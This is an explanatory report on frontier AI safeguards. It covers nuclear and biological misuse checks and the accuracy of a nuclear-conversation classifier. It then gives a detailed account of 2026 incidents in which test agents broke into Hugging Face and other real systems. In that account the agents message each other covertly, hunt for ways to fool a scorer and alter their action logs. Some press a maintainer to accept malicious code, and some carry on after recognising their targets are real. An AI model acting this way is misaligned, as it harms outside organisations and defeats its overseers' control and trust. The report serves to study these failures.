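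Developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so the checks must come before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open models for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining by an attacker, and developing reliable ways to make models "unlearn" dangerous abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for steps between open and closed release. A developer could, for example, give vetted researchers access first and publish the parameters only if tests found no serious danger. This would keep much of the benefit of open models, which the Hugging Face staff needed when the closed ones refused. However, it would work only with developers who agreed to wait.

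### Screening DNA orders

Some controls do not depend on the model. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. These checks apply equally to a customer who used a model with safeguards, an altered open model or a textbook, because carrying out a plan made with AI still requires physical materials.

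Screening protects little if some suppliers do not take part, and it is better suited to known pathogens than to the novel ones that CB-2 concerns. But a supplier can handle an ambiguous case better than a classifier can. It has a named customer and a delivery address, and it can hold an order for a few days while it asks questions, whereas a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds.

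## Nuclear weapons knowledge and the security of nuclear plants

Controls on physical materials matter even more for nuclear weapons, because nobody can order weapons-grade uranium or plutonium from a commercial supplier. In an AI policy, "nuclear" can refer to the danger that a model could help someone design a weapon, or to the danger that it could help someone steal material from a civilian nuclear site or sabotage a power plant. The first danger depends on the weapons knowledge in the model, while the second depends mostly on how well guards, barriers and computer security protect the site. AI developers have done more visible work on the first, though AI may well affect the second more.

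### Government testers and a student's bomb

Only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge whether a model's answers about them are dangerous, and in the United States most of those people work for the government. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the agency's experts began trying to make Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They tested the model in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

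A company also has a legal reason not to do this alone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government can restrict information about weapon design even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a model worked out a similar design, the government could do the same to its developer.

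### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier to detect worrying nuclear conversations between users and Claude. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

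Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

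Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. In preliminary tests, it detected 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Anthropic says 96.2 per cent of the classifier's labels were correct overall, which headlines reported as "96 per cent accuracy".

These three figures are consistent only if about three quarters of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, that means roughly 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. The absence of false alarms among those 80 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts would still flag none in a set of 80 about one time in twenty.

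The test is also limited because the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts. A high score shows that the classifier matches the agency's idea of a dangerous conversation, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a user who approaches the subject in a way the agency did not anticipate.

### How many flags would be correct

Worrying conversations are far rarer in real use than in the test. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 were worrying, ten million conversations would contain 100 worrying ones, and a classifier that detects 94.8 per cent of them would catch about 95. The number of harmless conversations it also flagged would depend on its false-alarm rate.

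| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 49% |
| none | 0 | 100% |

For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could make no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless conversations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it met this standard, Anthropic would need to run about 300,000 harmless conversations through it without a false alarm. Overall accuracy would not be a useful measure, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

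The table is probably too pessimistic, because very few conversations are about nuclear matters and the classifier is unlikely to flag a request for a recipe. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about nuclear matters, and that all the false alarms come from these. The ten million conversations would then include 9,900 harmless nuclear ones. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent, the classifier would flag about 356 of them, and about one flag in five would be correct. With a rate of 1 per cent, about half the flags would be correct.

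Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. If a second check like this dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms in the table's row with 1,000 of them, and kept all the true cases, 95 correct flags and 10 wrong ones would remain.

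A false alarm from a nuclear classifier also does less harm than one in biology, where a classifier that wrongly blocks a question interrupts someone's work. Anthropic introduced the nuclear classifier as an experimental way to monitor conversations, so a mistake mainly leads to a needless review and some loss of privacy for the user.

As an example of real detections, Anthropic says the classifier caught dangerous-looking prompts from its own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a fairer test than using prompts written to test the classifier, but it does not show that any outsider has tried to get weapons help from Claude.

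### Does the feared ability exist?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected in WIRED that the ability Anthropic fears is unsubstantiated. The published evidence does little to address her objection. The classifier's scores measure how well it recognises a worrying question, and they would be just as high if Claude's answers to such questions were useless. The NNSA's tests are directly relevant, but Anthropic's account of them omits what the models could do, whereas in biology there are published trials for outsiders to debate.

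Anthropic presents the classifier as a precaution. It says developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable, and that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. It used the same reasoning when it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before knowing whether the model needed them. This argument is more persuasive for a lightweight monitoring tool than for a burdensome restriction. It does not depend on today's models being dangerous, so the classifier is not proof that they have dangerous nuclear abilities.

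The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) points out that "safeguards" has an older and stricter meaning in the nuclear field, where safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material. Anthropic's classifier examines conversations with Claude, so it would not detect a theft that the thief never mentioned to Claude.

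The partnership also depended on politics. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI*). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The classifier runs on Anthropic's own service, so the order did not require the company to switch it off. But the NNSA cannot test new Claude models without using them, and only the NNSA can judge whether the list of indicators needs to change as models improve.

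### Why material is the bottleneck

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, while making plutonium takes a reactor and further processing. States own or license these facilities and guard them. Viruses are harder to control in this way because a person with a tiny sample may be able to grow more.

Theft is therefore the most plausible route to a weapon for a group without state backing, which limits how much design advice can help. Suppose such a group had a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it succeeded, a 1 in 2 chance of making a working weapon, for an overall chance of 1 in 200,000. A model that gave perfect advice on everything after the theft could at most double that, to 1 in 100,000, while one that made the theft ten times as likely would raise the overall chance to 1 in 20,000.

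These numbers are invented, and the second one matters a great deal. If a group with the material had only a 1 in 100 chance of making a working weapon, perfect advice could make success a hundred times as likely. Phillips's design suggests that knowledge was not a severe obstacle even in 1976, but it was only a paper design, which leaves out the engineering. A model's advice would also have to make up for whatever part of that engineering people learn only by practice. The same problem limited novices in the biology laboratory.

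The argument that materials are the bottleneck is weaker for states that already have reactors and uranium, since they may lack expertise instead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recent research suggests that AI may eventually help would-be nuclear powers overcome the obstacles to building a bomb. The people asking AI for this help would be trained engineers with a plausible civilian purpose. Anthropic has already found it hard to judge the aims of such users in biology, and a nuclear classifier would have the same difficulty.

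### The two worst outcomes at civilian sites

The most detailed public work on the second danger comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that helped to pay for the laboratory trial. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation for specialists in AI and nuclear security. The specialists considered only how frontier models might help an attacker, not the AI systems that nuclear sites use themselves. They also left out weapon design because they could not make much progress on it without classified information.

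According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the nuclear experts repeatedly named two outcomes as the worst: theft of material in a form and quantity that could be used in a weapon, and sabotage that released enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment. An attacker would need to reach the stored material for theft or the plant's safety systems for sabotage.

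Nuclear sites rely on two principles to stop attackers. Defence in depth surrounds a target with several independent layers of physical and computer security, so that no single failure lets an attacker through. The graded approach gives the strictest protection to the most dangerous targets, such as weapons-usable material. Operators also restrict information about layouts, transport schedules and security systems to make attacks harder to plan. Cameras and network monitoring are meant to detect an attack, and barriers to delay the attacker until a response arrives. One of these barriers is air-gapping, which keeps critical control systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

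The experts identified three ways in which AI might weaken these defences:

- A model could collect scattered public information about a site and draw conclusions from it that would once have taken an expert.
- It could help an attacker make and refine a plan, including by simulating different scenarios.
- It could help an attacker deceive or recruit staff, or create confusion during an attack with false messages and data.

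AI models make information easier to gather or use. The civilian nuclear industry has long told the public a good deal about its operations, which carried less risk when people had to request documents one at a time and read them themselves. A model can process all of them together, so a set of individually harmless documents may now reveal sensitive information even if nothing new is published.

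### Speeding up an old threat

The Forum concluded that AI would probably accelerate existing threats rather than create new ones. It also judged that physical barriers and mature security arrangements at nuclear sites limit the added risk, an advantage that biology and hacking lack. Both conclusions rest on expert opinion from preliminary discussions, not on experiments.

Even if AI only strengthens existing threats, it can still raise the risk substantially. Suppose a site has four independent layers of defence and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each. The attacker's chance of getting through all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI doubled the chance at each layer to 1 in 5, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000.

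The independence of the layers matters even more. If a deceived employee opened two of the four layers, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even if the attacker were no better at getting through the other two. Manipulating staff is therefore perhaps the most worrying of the Forum's three routes, since a person with legitimate access can undo several layers at once. Real sites try to prevent this by limiting what any one employee can do.

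The AI industry may also make nuclear plants less safe without anyone attacking them. The AI Now Institute warns that governments are loosening nuclear regulation to build plants faster for AI. It objects to using generative AI to speed up licensing, and to plans that depend on unproven reactors and unrealistic timetables. Classifiers and limits on model access would not address these problems, because the dispute is about regulators' standards. The evidence for it is in licensing decisions rather than tests of models.

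### Why developers cannot easily test the danger

A developer would need to know how nuclear sites are protected and where they are weak to test whether a model could help someone attack one. Much of that information is sensitive or classified. Without it, a developer cannot easily identify realistic routes to harm or write tests for them, and has little basis for setting capability thresholds like those that developers use for biology.

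A test could perhaps use an imaginary site, much as the AI Security Institute uses imaginary company networks. The Forum hopes to develop tests that need no classified information. These could show whether a model can combine documents and make plans. The harm from an attack would depend on how well those plans worked against a real site's defences, which the tests could not measure.

The Forum also found it difficult to identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself, the way instructions for making a pathogen are. Most of what would help someone attack a nuclear site, including ways to break into control systems and deceive staff, would also help them attack a dam or a refinery. The danger to nuclear plants is therefore largely a danger to critical infrastructure in general, and hacking tests measure some of it. One version of Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on an industrial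 control system, though the simulation had no active defenders.

In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure government computer systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The official said the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner went further, telling a committee that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems".

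The official's account is safer to rely on than Warner's, which was secondhand. It suggests that even networks with strict security can have flaws that a model can find. It does not show that nuclear plants are open to attack, because the official did not say that the tests covered any nuclear site, and the testers had the government's cooperation.

The Forum suggests that strengthening the security of sites may do more good than restricting models. The argument is sound up to a point, because a stronger barrier or a properly isolated control system, like DNA screening, works whatever model the attacker used. But the Forum's members would benefit from this conclusion, since it leaves most of the work to others. The Forum also says that developers could remove some information from models or use classifiers to flag certain requests, and that the nuclear industry could publish less information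 that models could use, but it doesn't say which industry should do what.

### Nuclear risk in company policies

Company policies reflect this uneven evidence. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement most closely, and only studies nuclear and radiological dangers. It reserves close tracking for dangers that meet all of its criteria. A nuclear explosion would plainly be severe and irreversible enough, but OpenAI presumably doubts that nuclear dangers meet the other criteria, since the shortage of nuclear material makes a route to harm less plausible and secrecy makes a model's ability hard to measure.

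Anthropic long grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones under the label CBRN. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the protections on Claude Opus 4 as a response to CBRN capabilities in general, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same heading. But in the *System card* (2025) for Opus 4, the threat models focused on biology, as did the tests, which covered topics such as virology and evading DNA screening. Anthropic's current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, refer only to chemical and biological weapons.

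Anthropic treats nuclear weapons differently because it considers the information too sensitive for a private company to assess alone. It therefore left the assessment to the NNSA and built the classifier from the agency's list. Developers usually say first what ability would be dangerous and then promise protections. Here, Anthropic has a safeguard but has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what finding would lead it to strengthen the safeguard or withhold a model.

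Adopting the whole CBRN category, as other companies do, is simple and leaves no obvious gap. However, it can suggest that a developer has examined four dangers when nearly all its evidence concerns one or two. OpenAI's separate treatment makes the lack of evidence easier to see, but it promises nothing definite if a model does turn out to have the ability.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the classifier. If they did, it would matter less whether a developer lists nuclear weapons as a tracked danger, because the developer could monitor for them either way.

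### Bringing the experts together

Proposals from 2026 mostly try to connect people who understand the models with people who know nuclear secrets. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stephen Herzog and four colleagues call for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They reason that developers are likely to notice a new ability first, but weapons experts are better able to judge whether it is dangerous. They also don't want to leave the decision to developers alone because, they say, the industry has often stopped short of restricting its commercially valuable models.

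*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles from a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. The organisers adopted them after hearing the discussions. One is that developers should assess new abilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. Another is that nuclear and biological facilities should be protected against AI-assisted attacks, including attacks meant to steal material. The principles are not binding and set no thresholds.

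They also address a third subject, the use of AI by the nuclear powers. AI systems must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and people must be able to review and override their recommendations. Governments have paid more attention to this subject than to the risk from terrorists or thieves. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in December 2025. But at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the final draft dropped specific language on AI-related nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

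The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, treats risk in *Converging Risks* (2026) as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. A classifier reduces the threat, a better-defended plant reduces the vulnerability, and emergency planning reduces the consequence. The formula is a way to organise the subject, since nobody has reliable values to put into it.

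The report's first recommendation is that government agencies acquire the expertise, tools and trusted contacts they need to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. It then sets out five groups of measures:

- better testing and early warning of dangerous abilities
- controls on the models themselves, including security, access limits and incident reporting
- stricter rules for AI in high-risk institutions
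- help for defenders, including delays in the release of abilities that favour attackers
- preparation for the failure of the other measures

For AI systems connected with nuclear weapons or facilities, the rules for institutions would require approval procedures that become stricter as the risk rises, independent review, and a record of what the system did. Nuclear sites already use a similar graded approach. These rules suit AI that a plant or a military command installs, but they would not restrain an outsider who uses a commercial model to plan a theft.

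The US government has since begun to set up classified tests of AI models, which could overcome the secrecy that hinders developers. But the tests under an executive order of June 2026 measure hacking ability. They may show whether a model threatens a plant's computers, but they are not designed to show whether it could help someone build a weapon or plan a theft of nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the head of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the work, because they already have secure facilities and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Similar assessors with nuclear expertise could examine the NNSA's unpublished findings on Claude and report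 whether they support a safeguard, without revealing the findings.

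## The Hugging Face break-in and other intrusions by developers' own agents

Testing a model's hacking skills can cause harm if the model reaches real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations.

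### From a training run to a break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The first signs appeared weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a file, although they were supposed to work separately. In late May, a team at the company saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. The security team's repair happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The people leading the repair did not know that agents had been communicating.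 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings like these.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test. That evening an agent given an impossible task set up a new place to exchange messages, and others soon found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

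On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Agents broke in the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. By 12 July they had spread across the company's systems. Their activity then fell. Many runs had ended by then, including the main coordinators' runs, and the agents had found little they could use.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

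OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in through a separate intrusion. Between 13 and 19 July its agents broke into the company's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the test, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were connected. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

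The known damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

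### What the agents were after

Hugging Face first concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. So they searched Hugging Face for records of other runs, which might show how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

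OpenAI says the attack gained the agents no extra marks, because its version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained their flags and the ones they already had were enough.

The finding on motive is based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drives their behaviour. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators warn that it made errors and could have misled them. Some of the attacking agents had experimented with altering the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it set the questions jointly with the investigators and could remove confidential information from the report.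 The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### How a narrow goal leads to an attack nobody ordered

Security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The name suggests a genie that grants a wish literally but ignores what the person plainly wanted.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for solving a task and 0 otherwise. If the permitted method works 60 per cent of the time, a forbidden method that works 2 per cent of the time is not worth choosing. If the permitted method cannot work at all, the forbidden one becomes the better option. The agent will then avoid it only if training has taught it to give enough weight to the rules as well as to score well.

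The record of the attack fits this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents stuck on a hard task ran for longer and had more time to find the messages, which may explain part of the difference.

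The number of agents also mattered, because an event that is rare for one agent can become likely across many. In a hypothetical test where each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 86 per cent. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery was available to all of them.

Communicating with each other also made the agents less restrained. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and it thinks they carried this habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. But some agents read the same messages and refused to join, so the model and the task did not make the attack inevitable. One of those agents called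 the attack "clearly unethical".

Training may have made such behaviour more likely through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had rewarded them for this.

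The best evidence that rewarded cheating can cause wider misconduct comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

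The comparison with the earlier version makes it likely that the training caused the change. However, the experiment used a single model trained unusually heavily on flawed tasks, and another AI model simulated the results of its actions. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Intrusions in Anthropic's tests

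OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

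Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. They were also running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public models.

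The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
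- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A fourth case came to light later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it happened in January, in a test built by the same partner, and that Anthropic did not find it until August.

### The 122 British runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

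In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

About 21 per cent of Mythos 5 runs showed such behaviour, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the agents could not complete the task within the rules. This error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

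The three sets of tests went wrong in different ways:

| Tests | How agents reached real systems | Usual safeguards | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | left an isolated environment | not applied | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three cases | connection open by mistake | switched off | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI | connection open on purpose | hacking classifiers switched off | AISI's security staff |

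None of the testers had live monitoring that stopped the agents when they began to misbehave. AISI came closest. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

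### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the paused training, though some high-risk training tasks still needed human review. OpenAI also paused some training after its own incident.

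The new precautions address the causes of the incidents. A classifier now blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that a task has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This began in early April, when the company judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and was not a response to the intrusions. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. Anthropic concedes that the security work overlooked tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

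### Careless engineering or a loss of control

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any expertise in AI, argue that the Hugging Face case does not show a machine acting of its own volition. They point out that training had rewarded cheating, some tasks were impossible, the test environment was poorly secured and OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off. They add that every prominent incident occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about people misusing AI.

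OpenAI's own results support much of this. Its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The company also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

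Careless engineering left a connection open, which explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. On 30 July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. A month later it also blamed two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. This conclusion is more credible because it was unwelcome for a company that sells the models. If training has given a model such a tendency, a better-sealed test can contain it without removing it.

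Whether the agents had a will of their own matters less than both sides sometimes suggest. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials regardless of why the agents attacked. A learned habit of pursuing a high score can also give an agent the disposition to reduce human control that the UK government described in 2023.

The incidents fit only part of the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but the operators could stop them once they knew. OpenAI's control therefore depended on noticing in time, and it took more than a week to notice. Even a tester as quick as AISI would have too little time to stop an agent that did lasting damage within an hour.

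Safeguards on public models reduce the danger, but those models carry out far more tasks in use than in any test. Suppose one long task in 1,000 led to an attack without safeguards, and safeguards cut this rate a hundredfold. A million such tasks would still lead to 10 attacks, down from 1,000. Nobody has published the real rate. It may be far lower, since few ordinary tasks involve hacking and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

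One of the investigators from METR and Redwood, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot", and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Stronger models could do more damage, but it is less clear that they would be more inclined to. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped by itself. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and in AISI's tests Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

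The legal position is also unsettled. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bruce Schneier asks on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control, and says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

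Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that a large botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, will appear within 6 to 12 months. The incidents offer only limited support for this. Mythos 5's malicious package spread to 15 computers before the registry's security software removed it, and Hugging Face cleared the agents from its systems within days. A large botnet would have to take over many more machines and stay on them while their owners tried to remove it.

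## GPT-6 Astra and what crossing a danger threshold triggered

Less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it found that its next model might be better at hacking than any it had built. On 1 September 2026 the company gave that model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber capability, which no earlier model had received. OpenAI had set out in April 2025 what it would do if a model reached that rating, so the case shows how well such a promise holds when it becomes expensive to keep.

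### What OpenAI promised at each level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with extra protections) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

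At the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls during development, protections against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use, and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical threshold, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This promise applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release, because a model this capable could do severe harm before then, for example if someone stole it or it attacked the company's own systems.

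The line between High and Critical is hard to draw. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first of these abilities is already close to the definition of Critical. Most of the remaining difference is in the words "many", "all severity levels" and "without human intervention", none of which OpenAI has quantified.

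### Four weeks from doubt to release

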